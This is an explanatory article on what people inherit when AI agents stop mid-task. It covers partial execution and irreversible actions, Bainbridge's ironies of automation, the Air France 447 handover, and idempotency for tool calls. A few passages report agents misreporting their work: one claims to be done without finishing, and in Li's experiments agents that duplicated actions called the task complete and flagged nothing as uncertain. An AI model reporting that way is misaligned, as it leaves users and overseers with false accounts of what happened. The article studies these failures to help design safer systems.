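# When an AI agent hands back control midway: partial work, irreversible actions and what a person can still undo

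## Why control returns to a person partway through a task

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or making payments. Agents often return control to a person before the task is complete, after some of those actions have taken effect. One user described such a case in June 2026 in the post *Critical Workflow Issue* on Google's developer forum. A coding agent using the model Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked for 2 hours and 9 minutes when the servers returned a "high traffic" error and the run ended. The new feature was unfinished, the program no longer worked, and the model could not resume the work. The user went back to an earlier working version on the code-hosting site GitHub and lost everything the agent had done.

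Most agents run on a simple loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness, meaning the program around the model, sends the model the user's request. The model replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as writing a file or sending a payment. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes to the user. The harness also records the tool calls and carries out a stop. (Usage varies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" in *Trustworthy agents in practice* for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under.)

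A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's conversation, such as an edit to a file. Reading a file normally has no side effects. Handback is the return of control from automation to a person before the task is complete, whoever or whatever causes it. If some steps have taken effect by then and others have not, the person is left with a partial execution.

It matters whether an agent stops between two tool calls or during one, but even a stop between calls can leave the work unusable. If an agent renaming a function in ten files stops after the sixth, every edit it started is complete, but the program is broken. The forum user's agent probably stopped between calls, because an overloaded model server rejects the harness's next query, which comes between tool calls. A stop during a call can leave a file half written, or a payment request without a reply, so that nobody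 knows whether the money moved.

### What ends a run early

In the mildest kind of handback, the agent pauses to ask the person a question. Anthropic gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it stops to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. Some receipts may already be in the system, but the agent starts nothing new while it waits for an answer.

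A refused permission also stops the agent between steps, because the harness checks for permission before it carries out an action. With OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool such as "cancel a customer order" as needing approval, and the run then pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. In Anthropic's equivalent, the Agent SDK, the model receives a rejection instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The blocked action has no effect, but anything the agent did before it remains in place.

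Limits on the length of a run also take effect between steps, but they can stop the agent at any stage of the task. Anthropic's documentation describes an agent that repairs failing tests in four passes through the loop. It runs the tests on the first pass, reads the files on the second, edits the code and re-runs the tests on the third, and reports on the fourth. A limit of two passes would end the run before the edit. A limit of three would end it with the repair in place and the tests passing, but with no closing message. Both runs would return the same error code. For a spending limit, the harness compares spending with the cap after each model response. Once the agent reaches the cap, the harness also stops any subagents (further agents working on parts of the task) still running in the background, which may be partway through their work.

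An agent that resumes after hitting a limit can report success without having finished the work. A developer describes one such case in *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*, where the agent's branch of the code held no finished work.

A time limit on a single tool call can expire while the action is still running. In OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers, the harness then aborts the call "where supported" and reports a failure to the model so that the turn can continue. If the tool does not support an abort, the operation may continue after the harness has recorded a failure. Other tool errors can also occur partway through a step, and the error message alone may not show whether the action took effect. The model often retries without help, so a tool failure returns control to a person only when the model stops retrying.

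People can interrupt an agent at any moment, including halfway through a command. Codex previously did not record interruptions in the history that the model reads, as Graika, jif-oai and Traut explain in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*. When the user sent another message, the model could repeat the abandoned work, for instance by re-opening pull requests (proposals to merge code). Their change adds a note that aborted commands "may have partially executed" and tells the model to verify the current state before retrying.

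When a monitor halts a run, how far the agent has got depends on a setting. By default, OpenAI's toolkit checks the user's input while the model runs and calls tools. This saves time, but tools may already have run when the input fails the check. A developer can make the check finish first, so that an input that fails stops the run before the first step.

A crash can happen at any point in a task, and it leaves the least complete record. Anthropic's SDK emits a final result after a crash, but that result may show a cost of zero and doesn't include a reason for the stop.

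### Why automation returns the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why takeovers tend to come at bad moments. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial processes such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate the work they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, including taking over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge reasoned that when an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will need unusual actions.

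This is a selection effect, and a made-up example shows its size. Suppose an automatic system meets 1,000 situations, 50 of which it can't handle. It returns 40 of those 50 to a person, along with 19 of the 950 easy ones out of caution. About two thirds of the 59 situations the person sees are hard, compared with one in twenty of the original 1,000. The automation may still be excellent, because the fewer easy cases it returns, the harder the average returned case is.

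Bainbridge added that the process may be in worse condition than a simple fault would leave it, because automatic control compensates for a developing failure and can "camouflage" the trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Someone who must take over quickly also acts on minimum information, whereas operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

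How much this matters depends on whether the process can stop. Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something must stabilise it, as the crew of Air France flight 447 had to when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

The argument roughly carries over to software agents. Difficult tasks tend to run longer, and a longer run is more likely to hit a server failure or reach a limit on passes or spending. So people will get back a disproportionate number of hard tasks even when the cause of the handback has nothing to do with difficulty. It is less clear whether a hard task also means a bad state at handback. A developer can usually leave a half-edited program on a laptop until morning, but often can't do that with a half-finished deployment to a live website.

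### What the usage data show

The largest body of evidence on how agents stop is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

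New users, with around 10 sessions of experience, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving individual actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. An approval request stops the agent before an action, but an interruption can come in the middle of one. As people gain experience, more of their handbacks may therefore happen partway through an action, though the study does not measure this.

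Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. To find out why, Anthropic had Claude analyse and group 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were these:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
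| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
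| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The table partly supports Bainbridge's argument. Both kinds of stop become more frequent as tasks get harder, as the selection effect predicts. But the reasons for stopping are mostly ordinary parts of collaboration. Only the slow or hanging agent and some of the corrections resemble the abnormal conditions a process operator faces. The table also covers only stops that the agent or the user chose, so it omits crashes and tool failures, which are among the most likely to leave a step half done.

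The second source is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which other companies run agents on Anthropic's models. Claude judged each call in context and classed 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The share of tasks that contain an irreversible action is higher, because one task can involve many calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, 100 tool calls would have roughly a 55% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since a customer-service agent may send email all day while a coding agent may never send any. Anthropic cannot measure the actual rate because it has no reliable way to group tool calls from the public interface into sessions.

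The study cannot show how many handbacks follow an irreversible action, because the interruptions come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering, and the 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions comes from different traffic. The other limits mostly affect that estimate. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, and they could not tell real actions from tests. The sample over-represents deployments that make many calls, such as repeated file edits, which probably lowers the irreversible share. Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on whether a backup exists, and the text around a tool call may not mention one. The data cover a single provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents have since taken on longer work.

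Later evidence also suggests that handbacks usually do little harm. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of their tasks with agents. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76.0% moved forward through human intervention and 1.0% remained unresolved. People mostly helped by providing information or changing the method. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% of cases and took it over entirely in 0.7%. Recollections are weak evidence, and a person who adds a missing requirement may still have some cleaning up to do. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that most handbacks set people back little more than a few minutes.

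In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 publicly documented failures of deployed AI systems. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect, and in 54 of those 60 the system was working with high autonomy. In 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a meaningful remedy. Wang and colleagues stress that these counts cover only reported incidents and don't show how often such failures happen. They do help explain why some handbacks come too late to prevent or undo harm. What a person can still do depends largely on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, and whoever deploys the agent sets that interval.

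A person who takes over needs to know what has already happened, what is still happening and what can be reversed. The forum user didn't need to know the first two, because a working copy of the whole project existed and the damage was apparently confined to the project. By contrast, if an agent stops halfway through emailing 400 customers about a price change, the harness's record shows which messages the agent asked to send, but the mail server may still be working through its queue. Someone can cancel the queued messages, but for customers who have already received one, the best remedy is a second email.

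## What the crew of Air France 447 took over

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At 02:10:05 UTC the next morning, the autopilot of the Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and nobody survived. The most detailed account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents to improve safety, not to apportion blame.

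Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders, which held about 1,300 parameters and two hours of cockpit audio. Investigators could then distinguish, often to the second, the state the automation left the aircraft in from the effects of the pilots' subsequent inputs.

### How the automation normally flew the aircraft

A pitot probe is a tube on an aircraft that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers compare this with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the airspeed. The A330 has three probes, which feed three separate calculations. The flight control computers normally use the middle value, so one bad reading does little harm.

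Several automatic functions need a valid airspeed. The autopilot steers, and the autothrust sets engine power to hold a chosen speed. The flight director shows two bars on each pilot's main screen. A pilot who steers so that the bars form a centred cross follows the path the computers have calculated.

Even when a pilot flies by hand, computers translate sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. In normal law, the computers limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do, so it can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

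A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. A larger angle gives more lift until the wing stalls. Lift then falls, drag rises steeply and the aircraft sinks, even with its nose pointing up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Slower flight needs a larger angle, so pilots guard against a stall mostly by watching their speed. The A330 does not display the angle of attack to its pilots.

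If the computers can no longer validate the speeds, they switch to a version of "alternate law". The stick still works much the same for climbing and descending, but the stall protection is gone. A stall warning replaces it, with a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound.

### The aircraft at 2 h 10 min 05

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest break eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. The captain had only implied that the less experienced copilot was in charge. They were in cloud at night, at 35,000 feet, near a cluster of tropical storms. Around 2 h 08 they had turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and had decided to slow to about Mach 0.8 (80% of the speed of sound).

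Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, the control law changed, and the autothrust disconnected a few seconds later. The table lists what the two copilots had to deal with over the next half minute or so, excluding the effects of their own actions.

| Part of the state | Condition | What the cockpit displayed |
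|---|---|---|
| Margin from a stall | About 1.5 degrees of angle of attack below the warning threshold | No angle of attack |
| Attitude | A gust rolling the aircraft to the right, in light turbulence | The roll |
| Airspeed | Wrong for 29 seconds on the left display, 54 on the standby instrument and at most 61 on the right | False speeds, and no message naming the fault |
| Altitude | Close to 35,000 feet | A reading about 300 feet too low |
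| Thrust | 84% of the reference fan speed, when level flight needed 95%, and locked there | A flashing message and a repeating chime |
| Stall protection | Lost, with only the warning left | "PROT LOST" and a red flag beside the speed scale |
| Flight director | Bars vanishing and returning, later in a different mode | The bars, with the mode shown separately |

The low thrust was left over from an unfinished operation, the closest thing on the flight to a partial execution. The crew had just selected a lower speed, so the autothrust had reduced power to slow the aircraft. It disconnected before restoring the power needed for level flight, and a function called thrust lock then held the engines at what should have been a temporary setting. The flying pilot unlocked the thrust and raised it 13 seconds after the lock engaged.

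The altimeter was otherwise working, but the false speed made it show a false altitude. The A330's sensors slightly misread the pressure of the surrounding air by an amount that depends on speed, so the computers use the measured speed to correct the reading. When the measured speed fell sharply, the correction changed and the displayed altitude dropped by roughly 300 feet. The flying pilot may have taken this for a real descent and pulled back to regain altitude.

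The crew also had little help in finding the cause. A monitor in the flight control computers, designed to detect blocked pitot probes, had triggered, but the central message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. The message "PROT LOST" appears for every version of alternate law, although some protections survive in each, so the pilots could not easily work out which ones they still had.

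### What the pilots' inputs added

The pilot flying said he had the controls and pulled the stick back and to the left. Over the next seconds he rapidly moved the stick left and right, almost from one stop to the other, while the nose rose to 11 degrees. The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. It should have lasted longer, but the false speeds had probably raised the threshold at which it triggers.

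The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. No airliner can sustain such a climb on engine power at that altitude, so it can climb that fast only by losing speed. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, an aircraft moves through the air at about 460 knots. If drag and thrust are left out, climbing 3,000 feet reduces that speed by about 80 knots. High drag made the actual loss larger.

The other copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot pushed the nose down somewhat, and for a moment the situation was nearly under control. By 2 h 10 min 36 s, the left display showed the correct speed again, 223 knots. Thirteen seconds later, the nose was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was controlled and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees.

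By then the flight director bars had returned in a different mode. Before the disconnection they had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude, but now they guided them to hold a set rate of climb or descent. The first target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate at the time. From 2 h 10 min 47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and following the horizontal bar meant raising the nose slightly. The flying pilot pulled back on the sidestick. At 2 h 10 min 51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began again and sounded for 54 seconds.

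He selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, with its pitch and angle of attack both at 16 degrees. Over about a minute, the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there until the end of the flight. The flight computers moved it in response to the nose-up inputs, without either pilot setting it directly. The BEA reproduced the movement by running those inputs through a simulation of the computers.

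A further simulation, of the aircraft itself, shows roughly which movements came from the air and which from the flying pilot's inputs. The gust caused the initial roll to the right, and his inputs caused the rolling that followed. His inputs also caused the climb, apart from small variations due to the air. So the crew took over a slightly disturbed aircraft with too little thrust and bad instruments, and within a minute they had stalled it.

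The captain came back at 2 h 11 min 42, 97 seconds after the disconnection, and faced a second handover that was much worse than the first. The altitude was about 35,000 feet, close to what it had been when he left, but the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had no time to ask them for the sequence of events, which he needed to make sense of the situation.

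The stall warning had also become misleading, because it could make pushing the nose down seem harmful and pulling up seem helpful. By design, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning stops. It stopped within seconds of the captain's return, while the aircraft was still stalled. When the flying pilot later pushed the nose down, the airspeed readings recovered and the warning started again, then stopped when he pulled up. At least twice, he responded to the warning by pulling up.

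### How long recovery stayed possible

The simulation of the aircraft suggests that the problem the two pilots took over from the autopilot was manageable. If the flying pilot had made no inputs, the aircraft would gradually have rolled further to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Alternate law tends to hold level flight without pilot input, so the BEA concluded that the situation called for moderate inputs, mainly to control the roll.

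Doing nothing would not have worked indefinitely, though. The simulation covers less than a minute, and in this form of alternate law an aircraft with too little thrust slows down until it stalls, even if nobody touches the stick. Someone had to keep the wings roughly level and restore the thrust. Airbus's published procedure for unreliable airspeed was to disconnect the automatic systems, set a fixed pitch and thrust, and then look up more exact values. It would have worked without any airspeed reading.

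The crew's chance of recovering the aircraft shrank over time. About 55 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the stall warning had been sounding for nine seconds, the aircraft was still climbing, and pushing the nose down would have brought it back within its limits. It is less clear when recovery became impossible. In its discussion of the stall warning, the BEA judged that it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned. But in its account of the end of the flight, it wrote that an extremely determined crew that understood the situation might perhaps have regained control even at about 2 h 12, as the aircraft passed 31,500 feet.

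The Paris Court of Appeal took a more favourable view still. Its list of the faults it found, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), cites experts who held that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude twice, but the court apparently means the descent, because it mentions the figure alongside an angle of attack of 41.5 degrees. The disagreement is hard to settle because the simulation of the aircraft is valid only within the conditions that test pilots have explored, and the aircraft had left those by 2 h 10 min 54.

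On any of these views, the situation was still reversible when the crew took over. Small corrections would have fixed it for most of a minute, and with every second after that, the correction had to be larger and better informed. This is a claim about the aircraft. Whether an ordinary crew could be expected to make those corrections, with false speed readings and no diagnosis, is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from other crews who faced the same failure.

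### How other crews fared

The BEA studied thirteen earlier losses of reliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and closely related A340s at five airlines. In all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate, where it stayed until landing in twelve cases. The speed indications were sometimes wrong for longer than on flight 447, in one case for 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

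All thirteen aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Apart from five deliberate descents, the largest of 3,500 feet, their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. The crews generally kept a cruising attitude or descended a little, and the probes cleared. Four crews did not recognise the situation as unreliable airspeed, and the investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen carried out the procedure or its emergency steps.

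These thirteen safe outcomes are good evidence that the state the crew inherited was recoverable, but they also show how weak the defences were. The crews had apparently never used the remedy that the designers relied on, and because nothing bad followed, nobody had a strong reason to ask why. The safe outcomes also don't show that the risk was low. Even if one crew in ten lost control in such conditions, the chance of thirteen in a row coming through would be about one in four. The thirteen were not a random sample either, because the investigators could study only events with enough data.

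Crew reports and statements from another set of seventeen events, two of which are among the thirteen, help explain how crews reacted. Few called for the procedure. Some faced so many warnings that they did not know which procedure to choose. Others were sure the speeds were wrong, so they didn't think a procedure for "unreliable" or "doubtful" speeds applied. Crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

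The closest match to flight 447 is a November 2003 incident on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Ice blocked at least two probes at 36,000 feet, and when the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled up, one of them with the stick all the way back. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard enough that people on board would briefly have been pressed up against their seat belts. The sequence lasted four minutes, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The pilots' startled first reaction was much the same as on flight 447, but they acted on the stall warning and undid their mistake each time.

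### Surprise, training and displays

The BEA attributed the pilot's violent first inputs to startle, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It found it harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. It ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty, but other possibilities remained, including his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, attention fixed on the roll or the messages, and overload.

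Fear of flying too fast probably also played a part. Pilots learn that excessive speed can endanger an aircraft and that heavy shaking may be a sign of it. On the A330, however, this shaking, called buffet, occurs only near a stall. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the flying pilot said he had the impression of too much speed, and he moved the thrust levers to idle. Pulling up and reducing thrust are sensible when an aircraft is flying too fast but dangerous in a stall.

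Neither copilot had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had done a simulator exercise on it some months earlier, but the speeds only disagreed and no failure messages appeared. Their stall exercises in training for the A320, an earlier Airbus type, took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is larger, and they knew the warning would come. The BEA was cautious about what better exercises could achieve, because trainees more or less know what failure to expect and a simulator can't easily startle them.

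The BEA report criticises the cockpit just as prominently. The stall warning had no specific visual counterpart once the speed limits had vanished from the display. An alert for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. After a disconnection, the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them, but the flight director bars reappear by themselves about a second after the speeds agree again. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the returning bars were valid. The BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the flying pilot, and questioned whether they should return automatically.

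The comparison with the other crews cannot show whether training or displays mattered more, because those crews flew the same family of aircraft and the four Air France crews among the thirteen had presumably had similar training. Poor displays and poor training were therefore present in many flights that ended safely. They are a much better explanation for the failure of flight 447's crew to correct a large nose-up input than for the input itself. But a design that depends on people needs to allow for an occasional bad first reaction, and very little on this flight could keep such a reaction from leading to the loss of the aircraft.

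Air France and Airbus had already decided to replace the type of probe on the aircraft, and Air France modified its first A330 on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European regulator had reviewed the icing events and decided not to make the change compulsory. The BEA found that the industry had concentrated on the probes and assumed that crews would manage any remaining failures with the procedure, an assumption that the record of earlier events already contradicted.

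### The 2026 judgment

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were legally responsible for the accident. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum, according to its summary of the judgment (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

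Several of the faults concern what the crew could know at the handover. The court held that Airbus should have added a general message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds, as soon as the first incidents involving all three probes occurred. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, for rating the failure as "major" when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded, and for not informing airlines properly. It faulted Air France for missing or unsuitable training and for giving too little attention to its own crews' reports of probe icing in 2008 and 2009.

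The Cour d'appel de Paris found that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the accident. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the safety investigation, which lists inappropriate inputs among the events that led to the crash and also discusses the regulators' decisions. The court and the safety investigators were answering different questions, but they largely agree on the facts about displays and training.

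In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced the same day that it would appeal the ruling to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. It pointed out that prosecutors, too, had argued against a conviction.

### Lost protections and hidden build-up

Before the handover on flight 447, the automation did little to hide a developing failure in the way Bainbridge warned about. The measured speeds began to fall at most about two seconds before the autopilot disconnected. The autopilot had been countering turbulence for about 15 seconds before it disconnected, but the turbulence was light and the autopilot was not masking a growing imbalance.

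The crew had lost the computers' protection against stalls. A minute earlier, the computers would have prevented a stall even if a pilot had held the stick fully back. After the change of control law, the same movement could cause one. The aircraft's path had not yet changed. Losing a protection does no damage by itself, and the loss shows up only when somebody makes a mistake that the protection would have caught.

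A hidden build-up is different, because the damage or strain already exists when the person takes over. Suppose one engine of an aircraft slowly loses power. The autopilot can keep the wings level by deflecting the control surfaces further, so the pilots see steady flight. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the pilots have to deal with the whole imbalance at once. If they did nothing, they would be in trouble within seconds, whereas the crew of flight 447 could have done nothing for a while and been fine.

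Some of the earlier airspeed losses came closer to this pattern. In two of the thirteen, the autothrust stayed on and the flight director bars stayed visible. The thrust swung between 48% and 100% of the reference fan speed while the speed readings were wrong. If the autothrust had disconnected at the bottom of such a swing, the crew would have taken over with far less power than flight 447's crew had. In another two, the crew re-engaged an autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both false. The BEA warned that an autopilot in that condition could command movements unsuited to the real speed. Prompt disconnection therefore had some advantage, even though it surprised the pilots.

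On Flight 447, a hidden problem built up after the handover. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall while holding altitude has to pull the stick back further and further, and so feels a stall approaching. In the A330's alternate law the pilot doesn't have to do this, and the BEA thought the missing cue could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall. The autopilot was off, but the automation that was still working moved the stabiliser to 13 degrees without a direct command from the crew, adding to a problem they did not know they had.

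Software agents can leave either kind of condition. If an agent switches off a database's deletion safeguard to make a change and then stops, the data may be intact, but the next careless command can destroy them, so the person mainly needs to restore the safeguard before doing anything else. If the agent has instead spent an hour retrying failed writes while a disk filled up, the problem already exists when the person takes over, and the retries have hidden it. Leaving that system alone may make things worse.

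## What is finished, unfinished or unknown when an agent stops

When an agent stops partway through a task, the harness's record usually shows what happened to most of its actions. The uncertain cases are the few tool calls that were still running when the agent stopped, and changes that the record never covered.

### The life of a tool call

Suppose an agent uses a payment service to refund a customer £40. The model requests the call. The harness logs the request, then starts the call by sending it to the payment service. The service makes the refund, which is the side effect, and returns a result. The harness then records the result. The agent can stop after any of these stages.

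| Last stage before the stop | State of the refund | What the record holds | What the person can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Not made | Nothing, or only the model's reply | Not run |
| Logged | Not made | A request without a result | Unknown outcome |
| Started | Not made, or under way | A request without a result | Unknown outcome, or still running |
| Effect made | Made | A request without a result | Unknown outcome |
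| Result returned | Made | A request without a result | Unknown outcome |
| Result recorded | Made | A request and its result | Finished |

So the same record can mean that no money has moved, that the refund is on its way, or that the customer already has it. If the service had returned an error instead, the last row would normally read "failed".

Each call therefore has one of five statuses:

- Not run: there is good evidence that the action never started, for example because the harness refused it.
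- Finished: a result or a later check confirms the whole intended effect.
- Failed: the attempt has ended without the whole intended effect, though it may have left part of it behind.
- Still running: something is still carrying out the action.
- Unknown outcome: the action started, or may have started, and nobody has confirmed how it ended.

These statuses describe what a person can establish. A refund that went through still has an unknown outcome until somebody checks.

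*Advanced error handling*, by the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat the result of even a general server error (status code 500) as indeterminate, because the operation may still have had side effects.

### Why a lost reply leaves the outcome open

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes three ways a network request can fail. The client may be unable to connect, the call may break off while the server is working, or the server may finish but lose the connection before it can reply. If the client never connected, it is clear that nothing happened. In the other two cases the client gets only a broken connection or no reply, which doesn't show whether a payment, for example, went through.

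Looking up the refund and resending it only if it isn't there works if a completed refund is already visible, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't work in general. Suppose a request times out at noon. It may have been lost, or it may be waiting in a queue and take effect at 12:10. Until 12:10, every lookup shows no refund in either case. To guarantee the refund if the request was lost, the agent must resend it at some point, say at 12:05. It will then also resend it if the request was only delayed, and the customer will get two refunds.

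Let T be the longest the agent takes to complete the task when the first request is lost, and let λ be the delay before a new refund shows up in lookups. If the first request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, a duplicate refund is certain. The proof assumes that the service cannot recognise a repeated request.

A known limit on the delay makes it possible to tell whether a request took effect. If no request can take effect more than 90 seconds after the timeout, and lookups can be two minutes out of date, then a check after three and a half minutes gives a definite answer. Few services publish such a limit, though. When Li simulated delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of episodes, and episodes took about 50 minutes on average.

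Li also measured agents' behavior in 25,930 episodes with nine recent models and six simulated services. The instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated the action in 56%.

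When an operation's outcome is unknown, the agent may already have retried it, so the person taking over could find that a refund was issued twice, once or not at all. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of which happened. In Li's main experiment, when agents had duplicated something, they reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes and listed no operation as uncertain in 80%.

A misleading lookup can also be worse than none. The strongest models duplicated 13% of writes when the service offered no lookup, compared with about 30% when it offered a lookup but no protection against repeats. Without a lookup, the models usually asked a human operator, who could see the service's true state in the simulation. A real operator often has only the same lookup as the agent and can make the same mistake.

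### What a log, a status query and a key each settle

A harness can log each call to durable storage before running it, a technique database engineers call write-ahead logging. After a crash, a call with no entry never ran, and a call with an entry but no result may have run, so somebody needs to check it. If the harness logged calls only after they ran, a crash between a refund and its log entry would make the refund look as if it had never run.

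The log doesn't show whether the marked call took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost replies for two small open models. With plain retries, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate. With a local journal of attempted changes, 51.7% did, because the journal, by design, had no access to the remote service. Both models are far weaker than current ones, but a better model would find no more information in the same journal.

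A client can query the service for an operation's status. *Handling failures*, from the advertising technology company Rokt, describes a lookup by operation number that returns "pending", "in progress", "completed" or "failed". The number comes in the service's response, so a client that received no response may not have it. Rokt tells such clients to repeat the request with the same idempotency key.

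An idempotency key is a unique label that a client creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt, so that repeated requests count once. Leach explains that when a client retries, the service processes the request normally if the first attempt never arrived, resumes or safely restarts the work if that attempt broke off midway, and returns the saved result without doing anything more if it succeeded.

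Stripe's idempotency keys have limits that matter when an agent hands back control. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older, still documented version of its interface saves the first response under each key and rejects a repeat whose details differ. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. After 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until someone has established the outcome of the first request. If the first response was a server error, a repeat returns the same error, which prevents a second refund but leaves it unclear whether the first went through.

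The key also has to stay the same across retries. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a key generated in the wrong part of a program changes when the program replays its steps, which defeats the key's purpose. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a rounded time. A retry that falls into the next time interval would get a new key, so the interval has to outlast any plausible retry. But with a long interval, two intentional, identical payments could count as one. A key built from the job and customer numbers avoids both problems.

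Li found that offering keys on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. The description of an extra key can affect whether a model reuses the valid one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models reused the valid key every time. Having the harness attach the key seems safer than leaving it to the model.

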